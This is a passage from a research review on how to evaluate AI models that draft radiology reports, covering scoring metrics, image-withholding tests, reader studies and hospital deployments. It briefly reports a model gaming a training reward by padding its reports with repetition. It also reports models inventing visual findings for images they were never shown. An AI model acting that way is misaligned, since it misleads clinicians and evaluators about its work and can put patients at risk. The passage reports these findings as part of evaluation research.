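Differences between the tasks could explain both results. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared frontier models with smaller ones on judging whether medical images line up. The smaller models matched or beat the frontier models on tasks the smaller ones had trained for, but were much worse at applying that skill in new settings. Harrison.Rad 1.5 trained on X-rays and mammograms, and its mock exam used X-rays, while RadLE's cases are rarer and more varied.

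| Test | Date | Cases | Comparator | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadLE 1 (superseded) | September 2025 | 50 | Radiologists 83%, trainees 45% | GPT-5, 30% |
| RadLE 1 (superseded) | November 2025 | The same 50 | The same | Gemini 3.0 Pro, 51% to 57% |
| RadLE 2.0 | By July 2026 | 200 | Radiologists, 988.7 of 2,000 points | Claude Fable 5, 758 points |
| Mock FRCR short cases | July 2026 | 16 sheets of 25 | Average pass mark 73.2 of 125 | GPT-5.4, median 44.0 |
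| Multiple-choice diagnosis | July 2026 | 13,390 questions | Harrison.Rad 1.5, 82.0% | GPT-5.4, 77.6% |

### How researchers score a drafted report

Researchers usually score a whole report by comparing it with the one a radiologist wrote for the same image. Suppose the radiologist wrote, "No pneumothorax. Small left pleural effusion. Heart size is normal." One model produces the same text without the word "no", so its draft reports a possible emergency that the patient doesn't have. Another model writes, "Minor left effusion without pneumothorax. Cardiac silhouette unremarkable." This draft is correct, even though its wording differs more from the radiologist's.

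**Word overlap** metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words or phrases a draft shares with the radiologist's report. All nine words of the first draft appear in the report (a precision of 1), and they cover nine of its ten words (a recall of 0.9). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.95. The second draft shares only "left", "effusion" and "pneumothorax" with the report, so its F1 score is 0.33.

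**Matching of extracted findings.** RadGraph F1 relies on software that picks out body parts and observations, labels each observation as present, absent or uncertain, and records how they relate. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) defines the score as the average of two F1 scores, one for these items and one for the relations. An item matches only if its text and label both agree.

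Removing the "no" changes the label on "pneumothorax" from absent to present. Seven of the eight items still match, for an F1 of 0.875. The relations all match, because none of them involves the pneumothorax, so their F1 is 1 and the average of the two scores is 0.94. The error lowers RadGraph F1, but no more than a wrong adjective would.

**Error counts by a language model.** GREEN uses a language model to count the findings that match and the clinically significant errors, in six categories:

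GREEN = matched findings ÷ (matched findings + significant errors)

The first draft has two matched findings and one error, so it scores 0.67. The second has three matches and no errors.

| Draft | Word overlap (F1) | RadGraph F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" left out | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.67 |
| Correct, in different words | 0.33 | About 0.2 | 1.00 |

Only GREEN ranks the drafts correctly, but a serious mistake can have little effect on the score of a long report. A draft with 19 correct findings and one invented pneumothorax would score 0.95.

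Mall and colleagues give real examples of the same problem. One model's answer for an X-ray of a worn neck was "Cervical spondylosis", which a clinician judged acceptable, but its RadGraph F1 was zero. The answer scored 0.819 on BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meaning. A model's reply that it could not tell, given for another image, received the same BERTScore.

In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) built a method that pairs individual findings and counts the significant errors, so that a radiologist can check each one. They measured how closely its ranking of reports matched radiologists' rankings, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On one set of chest X-ray reports, RadMatch reached 0.79 and GREEN reached 0.63. Radiologists agreed with one another at 0.81.

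Radiologists agree much less about which errors matter than about how many there are. On CT reports, their agreement was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. The researchers had planted errors in these reports and meant all of them to be significant, yet the radiologists rated as significant only 29% of the errors they logged. An automated count of significant errors therefore depends partly on whose judgement the developer adopts.

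Developers can also train a model to raise its score without improving its reports. In one experiment that Corbière and colleagues cite, researchers used GREEN as a training reward, and the model's reports grew up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition.

### Drafts compared with a blank normal report

*ReXrank* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is a public leaderboard for models that write chest X-ray reports. Its tests include a private collection of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. A leaderboard ranks models but does not show whether any of them is good enough to save a radiologist work. Two results from July 2026 have the same limitation. Harrison.Rad 1.5 had the best main score of the models its maker tested on public chest X-rays, and *ClinFusion* reports that its model matched or beat proprietary ones at writing reports.

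Corbière and colleagues added a more useful comparison. Radiologists often start from a template that describes a normal examination and edit it, so they scored the same normal report for every patient. A model that looks at the image should easily score higher than this report.

On MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of hospital chest X-rays, the template averaged 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model averaged 2.08. On CT, the model did significantly worse than the template in 38 of 41 tests. The models found some of the abnormalities that the template missed, but reported more that were not there.

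These were mostly research models built for medicine, not frontier general-purpose ones, so the results may not apply to the latest version of Gemini or ChatGPT. The template is still a good comparison for any drafting model. The method treats the original report as complete, so if a model correctly describes something the radiologist left out, it is counted as an invention. The researchers calculated that such cases were unlikely to explain the poor CT results on two of the datasets.

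### Does the output depend on the image?

Some of the fabricated findings suggest that a model was barely using the scan. Reports generated by Merlin, one of the CT models, described a prior hysterectomy in 84% of studies. The figure was 86% among patients whose original report described a prostate.

The simplest check is to withhold the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two Gemini models this way on six benchmarks, three of them medical. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. The researchers also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. It beat the frontier models, and it beat radiologists, who had the images, by more than 10% on average.

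The 70–80% figure overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a coin toss would get about 50% right. If a model scored 70% with the images, that would be 71% of its accuracy. The text-only model's result is harder to explain by guessing. The model must have learned patterns in how the questions and answer options were written.

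Asadi and colleagues proposed removing every question that any of the compared models could answer without the image. This eliminated about three-quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's score on a test of expert medical knowledge fell from 77.8% to 52.3%. Some of that fall was inevitable, since the procedure also removes easy questions and those a model guessed correctly.

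When the researchers asked about images they had not supplied, frontier models seldom pointed out that the images were missing, and they described specific visual details more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro's invented diagnoses were more often diseases than normal results. In a hospital, a radiologist could still receive a plausible draft after an X-ray failed to upload.

Swapping the image is a more precise test. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a particular finding was present, then repeated the question with another patient's X-ray. A perfect model would change its answer whenever only one of the two patients had the finding, and would otherwise keep it the same.

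The study tested five image-reading language models, all with freely downloadable weights. Three changed about half their correct answers when they should have changed all of them, and about a quarter when they should have changed none. LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about equally often whether it should have changed all of them or none.

On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the models scored between 50% and 73%. These models are weaker than the best commercial ones. Some responded sensibly when the image was obviously wrong. For example, when shown a photograph of a cat, Gemma-4-26B usually replied, "I cannot answer this question because there is no chest".

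Newer models clearly get some information from medical images, but questions with images remain a weakness. García-Hidalgo and Campos Pavón (2026), in *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models*, gave versions of GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 the 2026 Spanish exams for entry to specialist training in four health professions. The best result was 94.8%. For questions with images, the odds of a correct answer were about a third of the odds for other questions when the researchers supplied the image, and about a ninth when they withheld it.

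A request to draft a report contains fewer clues than a multiple-choice question, so a model should be less able to guess from the wording. But drafting tools may receive the patient's history and earlier reports, and a model could score well on stable patients by repeating the previous report. Developers could test for this by keeping the text the same but substituting an image with a new abnormality.

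### Repeated answers, changed prompts and familiar cases

Most benchmark scores come from a single answer to each question, but a general-purpose model may answer differently if asked again. Datta and colleagues ran Gemini 3.0 Pro three times on the same 50 cases, and it scored 29.5, 26 and 30. The average doesn't show how often the model changed its diagnosis for an individual patient, because gains on some cases can cancel out losses on others.

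*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured consistency in November 2026 with simple, non-medical questions arranged in groups of four related prompts. The top five models were right 96–98% of the time on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a group. Most of that drop would be expected from small error rates adding up, because four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed only 89% of the time. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across all 18 models.

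*The illusion of readiness* (2025) describes tests of six leading models of the time, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. Trivial changes to the prompt reversed some answers. Those models are now out of date, but the test is still relevant to drafting because every hospital could write its own prompt, and a score obtained with one prompt may not hold for another.

A model may also have seen the test cases during training. Many medical benchmarks use public images, and their questions and answers are often online too. Asadi and colleagues found that just naming the dataset in the prompt raised accuracy significantly, which suggests that the models had already learned something about the dataset.

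Private cases, such as RadLE's, reduce the risk of memorisation but don't remove every shortcut. The text-only chest X-ray model also did well on questions its developers had held back, because those questions followed the same patterns as its training questions.

### Benchmarks and FDA's standalone tests

The standalone tests that FDA accepts for triage software are narrower than benchmarks. Aidoc, for example, claimed that its body CT product could flag 11 named conditions, and the product had to exceed a set AUC for each one.

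A benchmark usually has no equivalent of that claim or that threshold. Nobody decided in advance what RadLE 2.0 score would make a model safe to use, or for which patients. A model can also have a high average score despite a dangerous weakness. One that was excellent at finding pneumonia and poor at finding pneumothorax could still rank first, but would fail a test that set a minimum score for each condition.

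The test cases differ as well. FDA expects a maker to sequester its test cases from the developers. A company that licenses a general-purpose model often can't tell which public images the original developer used for training, so it would need to collect new cases or use a private set with reliable access controls.

A maker could bring a benchmark much closer to a standalone test, which would give good evidence about the drafts. The maker would have to fix the model version, prompt and settings, specify which findings the draft covers, and choose a pass mark for each finding before seeing the results. It should also run each case several times and include some cases with missing or mismatched images.

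### What a high score cannot show

A high score on such a test would be a good reason to prefer one model to another, or to fund a reader study. A low score could rule a model out cheaply. There is little point in paying radiologists to try a model whose drafts contain more serious errors than a blank normal template.

The benchmark scores the drafts before a radiologist edits them, so it can't show how many errors would remain afterward. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, and radiologists working alone would make a serious error in 30 of the same 1,000 reports. If they catch 90 of the model's errors and add none of their own, 10 remain, and patients are better off than if the radiologists had worked alone. If they catch only 40, 60 remain and patients are worse off.

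Some errors are easier for radiologists to catch than others. Almost any radiologist would delete a hysterectomy from a man's report. Another CT model in Corbière and colleagues' tests, CT-CHAT, reported atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) in 49% of patients whose original report did not mention it. Atelectasis is common and can be subtle, so a busy radiologist might well leave it in. An automated error count may give the two mistakes equal weight.

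Corbière and colleagues also pointed out that a draft with fewer errors than the template does not necessarily save time, and they proposed a reader study as the next step. Several groups have had radiologists edit AI drafts, either before that proposal or since. Only studies of this kind can measure both the time taken and the errors that remain.

### If the model is accurate enough

One objection is that this matters less as models improve. Suppose serious errors appear in 5 of 1,000 drafts, compared with 30 of 1,000 reports by radiologists working alone. Radiologists who approved every draft without looking would then make fewer serious errors than before. Automation bias would be fairly harmless, and the main danger would be radiologists wrongly changing correct drafts. This danger is plausible because physicians using Chest-CAD were much less accurate than the software was in its standalone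 test.

Models are improving quickly. On RadLE's first set of cases, the best score rose from 30% to more than 50% in about two months. Morton, in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, reported a similarly large improvement on Japan's exam for radiologists by o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* describes frontier models as reaching an "inflection point" in assessing whether images line up. That task is useful for quality control, but much easier to define than drafting a complete report.

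No result described here shows that a general-purpose model has reached the necessary accuracy at drafting. Proving it would take a very large test. To show with 95% confidence that a model misses fewer than 1% of cases of one finding, a developer would need to test it on about 300 patients with that finding and see no misses. For 100 findings, that means about 30,000 positive examples, although one patient can supply several. Examples of common findings would be easy to collect, but some dangerous findings are rare.

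The reference standard would have to improve too. If one radiologist's report is treated as the correct answer, a better model will appear to make errors whenever it disagrees with that report. Makers would need biopsies, follow-up or expert panels for many of the cases, as in a good reader study.

A maker that relied on this argument would also be changing its claim. Instead of relying on a radiologist to make the draft safe, it would be claiming that the draft is safe even if the radiologist adds nothing. That is close to a claim of autonomous interpretation, for which Diab and Lotter would require prospective studies. The maker could then face a harder test than a retrospective reader study.

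## Reader studies and clinical use of AI-drafted reports

Several groups have given radiologists AI drafts to edit, timed them, and asked other experts to judge the finished reports. Most of these studies used chest X-rays. The studies have found fairly consistently that drafts save time, but there is much less evidence on whether radiologists catch the drafts' mistakes.

### Five radiologists and 758 chest X-rays

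Eun Kyoung Hong, the radiologist who asked whether her colleagues might come to accept mediocre reports, led a reader study published in *Radiology* in March 2025. According to AuntMinnie's *Generative AI model validated in chest x-ray study*, five radiologists interpreted 758 chest X-rays without help. In a second session, they started from drafts by AIRead, a model from the Korean company Soombit.ai.

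Average reading time fell 42%, from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds. Two thoracic radiologists then scored the reports for quality on a five-point scale. The median score was 4.5 in both sessions, but the range containing the middle half of the scores went from 4–5 to 4.5–5. That change was statistically significant but small.

The researchers checked accuracy on 258 of the X-rays. Diagnostic Imaging's *Study* gives the radiologists' sensitivity for several findings:

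| Finding | Without drafts | With drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Widened mediastinum (the central chest) | 84.3% | 90.8% |
| Pleural lesions | 77.7% | 87.4% |
| Consolidation | 56.8% | 74.7% |
| Lung opacity | 28.8% | 51.3% |

Lung nodules were an exception. Unassisted radiologists found 86.7% of them, compared with 80% for the software, though it is unclear from the article whether the 80% is for the drafts alone or for radiologists using them.

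The five radiologists also performed more alike with the drafts. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2% to 80.7% without drafts and from 71.1% to 80.8% with them, so the least sensitive reader gained about 17 points or more. Specificity ranged from 84.9% to 93.4% without drafts and from 85.2% to 87.3% with them, so the reader who started at 93.4% lost at least six points and raised more false alarms.

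This convergence could be a problem when a second radiologist looks at the same patient. A second opinion is useful partly because two people tend to make different mistakes. If both start from the same draft, they are more likely to make the same mistakes.

For one X-ray in the study, three of the five readers reported a nodule in the first session. The draft instead described "scattered pulmonary granulomatous calcifications", which are usually harmless scars from an old infection. Four readers adopted that description in the second session, and only one still mentioned a nodule. The draft may have spared the patient an unnecessary follow-up scan if it was right, but if it was wrong, two radiologists gave up a correct finding.

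All five radiologists in the earlier study read without drafts first, so practice may explain part of the 42% reduction. In a later experiment by Hong and colleagues, five radiologists used another drafting model, KARA-CXR, on 756 chest X-rays. Their average reading time fell from 25.8 seconds at the start to 19.3 at the end, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. They had drafts throughout, so this 25% reduction must have come from something other than the introduction of drafts, such as practice or growing trust.

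The *Radiology* study had other limits. In an accompanying editorial, Paul Babyn and Scott Adams pointed out that AIRead worked from only a single X-ray, without earlier images or the patient's history. Researchers from Soombit.ai took part in the study, and the corresponding author disclosed an employment relationship with the developer, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*.

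### Reader studies on CT and MRI

A CT scan can contain hundreds of images, so a good draft could save far more time than it would for an X-ray. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Astra*, tested their CT drafting model at an outside hospital without adapting it to that hospital's scans. Six radiologists wrote chest and abdominal reports with and without drafts. Three had been licensed within the past five years, and three had been licensed for five to ten years. Two senior radiologists scored the reports without knowing which ones had started as drafts.

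The radiologists wrote chest reports 29.6% faster with the drafts, and their abdominal reports were 11.3% more complete. A radiologist can make a report more complete without making it more accurate, by leaving in findings that the model invented. The senior radiologists scored accuracy separately, but Wang and colleagues mainly highlight speed and completeness.

Other tests on large scans have been weaker. Radiologists who used the model in *NV-Reason-CT* (2026) reported that their average time per case fell from 26.25 to 13.13 minutes. They also rated statements such as "The AI did not bias me toward incorrect conclusions". Such ratings are a poor way to detect automation bias, because radiologists usually reject misleading suggestions they notice. The researchers describe the ratings as preliminary perceptions and recommend separate tests of accuracy and safety.

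*AI-Assisted Brain Tumor MRI Reporting and Treatment-Planning Segmentation* describes a test with two neuroradiologists. The more experienced one, with 25 years in practice, took 42.9 minutes to report 30 cases without AI and 27.9 minutes with it. Two readers are too few to show how much the saving would vary among radiologists.

### Ratings of unedited drafts

Several groups have asked experts to rate AI drafts, which is easier than having radiologists edit them. In an early example, *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Chest Radiograph Interpretation in the Emergency Department* (Huang, Neill and colleagues, 2023), emergency physicians rated reports on 500 chest X-rays. They rated the AI's drafts about as accurate as the hospital radiologists' reports, and better written than those from an outside teleradiology service. Seven thoracic radiologists later found KARA-CXR's drafts about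 as acceptable as reports by radiologists, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiologists deem AI x-ray reports clinically acceptable*.

The systematic review *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a larger comparison, in which raters accepted 70.5% of the AI's chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of the radiologists' reports. They recorded false findings in 11.3% of evaluations of the AI's reports, compared with 9.7% for radiologists, and missed findings in 18.5%, compared with 17.8%. The AI's results were close to the radiologists'. Because the raters rejected more than a quarter of the radiologists' reports, a low acceptance rate may reflect strict raters as much as a poor model.

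Tanno and colleagues tested an earlier model, Flamingo-CXR, in a 2024 *Nature Medicine* paper. According to the same review, at least half of the raters considered its drafts as good as or better than clinicians' reports for 77.7% of X-rays in one dataset and 56.1% in another. Clinically significant errors occurred in both the AI's and the clinicians' reports.

The Flamingo-CXR study also included AI drafts that had been edited, which is closer to how hospitals would use the software. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) write in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* that radiologists preferred reports written without AI to the edited drafts on a public set of US hospital X-rays, but not on another set. Editing an AI draft therefore does not guarantee a report as good as one written from scratch.

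Raters who have only the X-ray may overlook the same subtle abnormalities as the model. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, chose emergency patients who also had a CT scan on the same day. This makes a stricter check possible, because CT can reveal abnormalities that are hard or impossible to see on an X-ray. They tested five models, including AIRead, and one author works for AIRead's maker.

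### Evidence on general-purpose models

In these studies, radiologists edited drafts from X-ray and CT models that were all built or adapted for medical images. The evidence on general-purpose models comes mostly from ratings of unedited drafts, and the models tested are old. In one comparison of chest X-ray reports, raters ranked GPT-4Vision's last 73.6% of the time, according to EMJ's *Generative AI Model Could Enhance Reporting of Chest Radiographs*.

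*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models on 300 chest X-rays. Janus-Pro, a general-purpose model from DeepSeek, had an average quality score of 1.57, and ChatGPT 4o scored 1.70. Janus-Pro-CXR, a version of Janus-Pro that the researchers had trained further on chest X-rays, scored 3.22.

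The extra training clearly helped, but style may explain some of the difference. Janus-Pro-CXR had learned to write like the hospitals' radiologists, whereas the reports by ChatGPT 4o and Janus-Pro were easy to tell from real ones. The evaluators were therefore not truly blind to which reports came from general-purpose models. Those models might have scored better with a few example reports in the prompt, and current models are much stronger.

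One study tested a general-purpose model with readers, though not for drafting reports. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* describes the study, which used ChatGPT-4V on ultrasound scans of cystic kidney masses. The model's AUC was 0.688 at best, about the same as a junior reader's 0.715 and well below a senior reader's 0.832. Junior readers still performed closer to the senior reader's level when they used the model. A model that is no better than its user can help if the two make different mistakes and the user can tell which is right.

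### Accepting false statements and overlooking omissions

A radiologist can check a false statement by looking at one part of the image, but has to search the whole image to find an omission. Radiologists could therefore be good at removing false statements and still overlook many omissions.

Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias in mammography in a 2023 experiment. Radiologists saw a suggested BI-RADS category with each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made some suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience rated fewer mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, though the most experienced were the least affected. A suggested category is much like the impression in a drafted report, because it gives the radiologist a conclusion to accept or reject. The experiment did not test how radiologists respond to omissions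 from a longer text.

In a small test in *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation*, one radiologist reviewed 100 AI-drafted reports alongside the X-rays and found clinically significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist reviewed the same drafts with the model's written reasoning about each part of the image, and found errors in the same eight drafts and in three more.

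On the first review, then, the radiologist had passed three of the 11 drafts that they later judged to be wrong. The true share could be higher, because the radiologist may have missed some errors both times. The radiologist also knew that the task was to look for errors, and most people would not read X-rays that way late in a shift. Showing the reasoning may have helped, although a second look alone might have done the same. Showing it also raised the median review time from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds, an increase of 18 seconds, which is more than the 14 seconds that radiologists saved by using AIRead's drafts in Hong's study.

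In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026) tested a report-drafting tool at a hospital in Singapore. The tool uses the output of Lunit's detection software, which looks for 10 findings on chest X-rays. The radiologist sees each suspected finding as a tag with a probability and a heat map, then accepts or rejects it. The tool puts accepted findings into a template, and the radiologist can add others by hand. The hospital recorded which findings radiologists removed and added.

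Across 1,054 X-rays, radiologists removed at least one AI finding in 46.7% of cases and added one in 3.1%. The researchers describe the removals as active clinical oversight, and the removals do show that radiologists were not simply approving everything. But the low rate of additions could mean that the software missed little or that radiologists seldom looked for what it had missed. The study did not assess diagnostic accuracy, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

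Reading times in the same study are somewhat concerning. For X-rays that the software had classified as normal, radiologists finished the report in a median of 12 seconds, down from two minutes without it. If the software overlooks a small nodule and finds nothing else, it will classify the X-ray as normal, which puts it in the group that radiologists read fastest.

Radiologists may also become more accepting as they get used to the drafts. In Hong's experiment with KARA-CXR, the share of drafts that radiologists approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% during the experiment. Overall, they approved 68.9% of drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% for abnormal ones. The researchers interpreted the rise as growing confidence. They wrote that it did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports, and recommended studying how longer exposure changes what radiologists accept. Fewer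 edits could mean that radiologists had stopped making pointless changes to wording, or that they were letting more errors through.

The style of the draft might affect how easily radiologists notice an omission. Wang and colleagues removed statements about absent findings from Astra's training reports, so the model learned to describe only abnormalities. A conventional draft that states "no pleural effusion" can mislead the radiologist, but it could also remind them to check. None of these studies compared the two styles.

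### Northwestern's deployment

Northwestern Medicine, a health system with 12 hospitals, developed its own model for drafting reports on X-rays of every part of the body. The model has about 211 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and was trained on the health system's own reports. Its prompt includes the reason for the examination, an earlier X-ray, and the radiologist's name, so that the model can imitate that radiologist's style.

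Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues studied its use in live clinical work between November 2023 and April 2024. The draft was available within seconds as a template in the usual reporting software, and radiologists with access could choose to use it. The researchers compared 11,980 examinations that radiologists reported using the draft with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they first used the model.

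Average documentation time per examination fell 15.5% with the model, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. Given the margin of error, the true reduction could be from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists at the same institution who did not use the model showed no comparable change, so a general speed-up in the department is unlikely to explain the result.

Radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The number of words they changed, added or deleted equalled a median of 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other body parts. The researchers found no sign that the drafts saved less time for those other parts. A draft may still be useful when the radiologist rewrites much of it, perhaps because it fills in the routine text.

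Other radiologists reviewed the quality of 800 reports without knowing which half had started as AI drafts. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy or writing quality. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the AI-assisted reports with an addendum, compared with 16 of the earlier reports. These results are reassuring about common errors, but addenda include only the mistakes that someone noticed.

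The review was too small to show much about rare emergencies. In a separate test, the researchers had software search the drafts of 97,651 X-rays for unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. There were 33, and the system flagged 24 of them. For the other nine, the draft reported no significant pneumothorax. The radiologist had described eight of these nine as small, suspected or uncertain.

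At that rate, the 11,980 examinations that radiologists reported with drafts would include about four such pneumothoraxes, and the drafts would miss about one of them. The 400 AI-assisted reports that reviewers checked would probably not include any of them. Northwestern's study therefore could not show what radiologists do when a draft misses a pneumothorax. Many of the radiologists who reported the nine missed cases probably never saw the draft, because only some had access to it.

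The same test showed a possible benefit. The system produced its flags in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists who called the clinical team did so after a median of 24.5 minutes. In one case, the preliminary reading missed a large pneumothorax, so the emergency department sent the patient home. The hospital called the patient back six hours later. Clinicians could not see the flags during the test, so the flags did not change anyone's care.

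The deployment was not randomised. Radiologists decided when to use the template, and they may have chosen it for examinations that were easier or better suited to a draft. The researchers acknowledge that they need further experiments to confirm the results. *Northwestern Medicine Pioneers Generative AI Radiology Tool, Boosting Efficiency Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025), a news release that Applied Radiology republished, described the results less cautiously and put the productivity gain at "as much as 40% in some cases".

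Northwestern has since extended the approach to CT. AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* (2025) describes an evaluation of 52,230 CT scans, mostly of the brain, abdomen and chest, using AI-assisted reports from January to April 2025. The researchers again compared the AI-assisted reports with earlier reports by the same radiologists, so this evaluation wasn't randomised either.

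### Junior radiologists in China

Bai and colleagues ran a concurrent comparison instead of relying on earlier reports. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one junior radiologist wrote a report using a draft from Janus-Pro-CXR and another wrote one without it. Reports took an average of 120.6 seconds with the draft and 147.6 seconds without it, a saving of 18.3%. The saving was almost as large, at 16.4%, for patients with three or more findings.

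Expert raters gave the AI-assisted reports an average quality score of 4.36, compared with 4.12 for those written without AI assistance. Scores for agreement with the reports' content rose from 4.14 to 4.30 with assistance. In direct comparisons, at least three of the experts preferred the AI-assisted report for 54.3% of patients.

These modest improvements were in the junior radiologists' reports, which a senior radiologist revised and finalised before the hospital issued them. The senior radiologist might have corrected the same mistakes without AI, in which case the patient would have received an equally good report.

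The two sets of reports also came from different people, so some of the gap may reflect differences in their skill. The statistical test treated the 296 patients as the only source of variation, whereas a multi-reader multi-case analysis would also have accounted for differences between radiologists.

### How much time drafts save

Every study that timed radiologists found a saving, but the size varied widely.

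| Software and images | Setting | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northwestern's model, X-rays | Live work | 189.2 s | 159.8 s | 15.5% |
| Janus-Pro-CXR, chest X-rays | Live work | 147.6 s | 120.6 s | 18.3% |
| Astra, chest CT | Reader study | Not listed | Not listed | 29.6% |
| Brain tumour MRI, senior reader | Past cases | 1.43 min | 0.93 min | 35% |
| AIRead, chest X-rays | Reader study | 34.2 s | 19.8 s | 42% |
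| NV-Reason-CT, CT | Reader assessment | 26.25 min | 13.13 min | 50% |
| Lunit-based template, chest X-rays | Live work, then the same cases again | 2 min (median) | 0.53 min (median) | 73% |

The two studies that compared drafts with ordinary reporting in clinical practice found the smallest percentage savings, but the drafts saved 27 to 29 seconds per report, about twice as much as AIRead saved in the laboratory. Radiologists in a hospital also have to read the patient's history, look at earlier images and deal with interruptions, and a draft doesn't shorten most of that work. A hospital that applied AIRead's 42% to its own reporting times would probably overestimate the time saved.

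The 73% from Singapore needs particular caution. The eight radiologists reported X-rays from the live worklist, then reported the same X-rays again with the tool at least four weeks later. They may have remembered some of the images, and the second reports did not affect anyone's care. The hospital also used different software to record the times in the two sessions.

Time savings may depend on how many images are normal. In Singapore, the median time fell by 90% for X-rays in the normal category but by only 36% for the 28 critical ones, and the confidence interval for the critical X-rays included zero. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* cites a study of 18,680 chest X-rays in which AI saved time only on images where it found nothing. However, the Northwestern study found savings across many kinds of abnormality, and Bai and colleagues found them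 for complex cases too. Drafts that describe an abnormality in full may save more typing than software that only marks it.

### Aidoc's figures for First Read

Aidoc has published the most favourable accuracy figures for a commercial drafting product. According to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026), the company released preliminary results in late November covering more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases. Specialist radiologists rated the reports on a scale adapted from RADPEER, a standard peer-review system, without knowing which ones Aidoc's First Read had helped to produce.

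| | Without First Read | With First Read |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer agreed with the report, chest X-ray | 93.9% | 96.2% |
| Reviewer agreed with the report, CT | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Discrepancies likely to be clinically important, chest X-ray | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Discrepancies likely to be clinically important, CT | 4.4% | 2.4% |

Aidoc describes the CT result as a 45% reduction in discrepancies. That is about 20 fewer per 1,000 scans, which would still be a substantial benefit. The reviewers judged the reports after radiologists had used the drafts, so these figures are more relevant to patients than ratings of the drafts alone.

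Aidoc's X-ray results don't necessarily conflict with Northwestern's finding of no difference. If Aidoc's rates had applied to the 400 reports in each half of Northwestern's review, reviewers would have found about 19 important discrepancies without the drafts and 13 with them. A gap that small could easily arise by chance.

Whether First Read caused the improvement depends on how cases were selected to be read with it. If radiologists used it more often for simple scans or on quiet shifts, those reports would have had fewer discrepancies anyway. An independent study that assigned cases at random would settle this. The reviewers' agreement is also a weaker reference standard than a biopsy or follow-up.

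### Trainees and long-term skill

Less experienced readers often have the most to gain from a draft. *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025) compared three ways for residents and medical students to report chest X-rays: free text, a blank structured form, and a structured form prefilled by AI. The blank form made them faster without changing their accuracy, and helped them keep their eyes on the image. The prefilled form made them more accurate, but the AI alone was even more accurate, so the readers must have rejected some correct suggestions or added errors of their own.

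Better reports with AI don't show that trainees are learning. Residents normally write a report themselves and then see how a senior radiologist changes it. If a model writes the first draft, they may get less practice at searching an image and deciding what matters. Northwestern's study didn't test this, because the researchers excluded examinations involving trainees.

The closest evidence on long-term skill comes from a study of software that detects lung nodules. In *Shifts in Pulmonary Nodule Detection After Stopping AI Assistance*, radiologists reread 980 scans without AI that they had originally reported with it. They reported at least one nodule in 26.5% of the scans, down from 37.8% with AI. After three months without AI, they read the same scans again and reported nodules in 43.2%.

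One explanation is that the radiologists had come to rely on the software and needed time to recover their old habits. But they did the later readings from the images alone, which may have lowered the second figure, and by the third reading they had already seen every scan twice. The study also had no reference standard, so some of the additional nodules may not have been real.

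## What a reader study must change for a model without a single task

The reader study that FDA recommends for detection software suits a product that looks for known findings, gives the same output for the same image, and doesn't change after the test. A general-purpose model that drafts reports meets none of these conditions. Investigators can adapt most of the design, but some changes are expensive, and some questions need a different kind of test.

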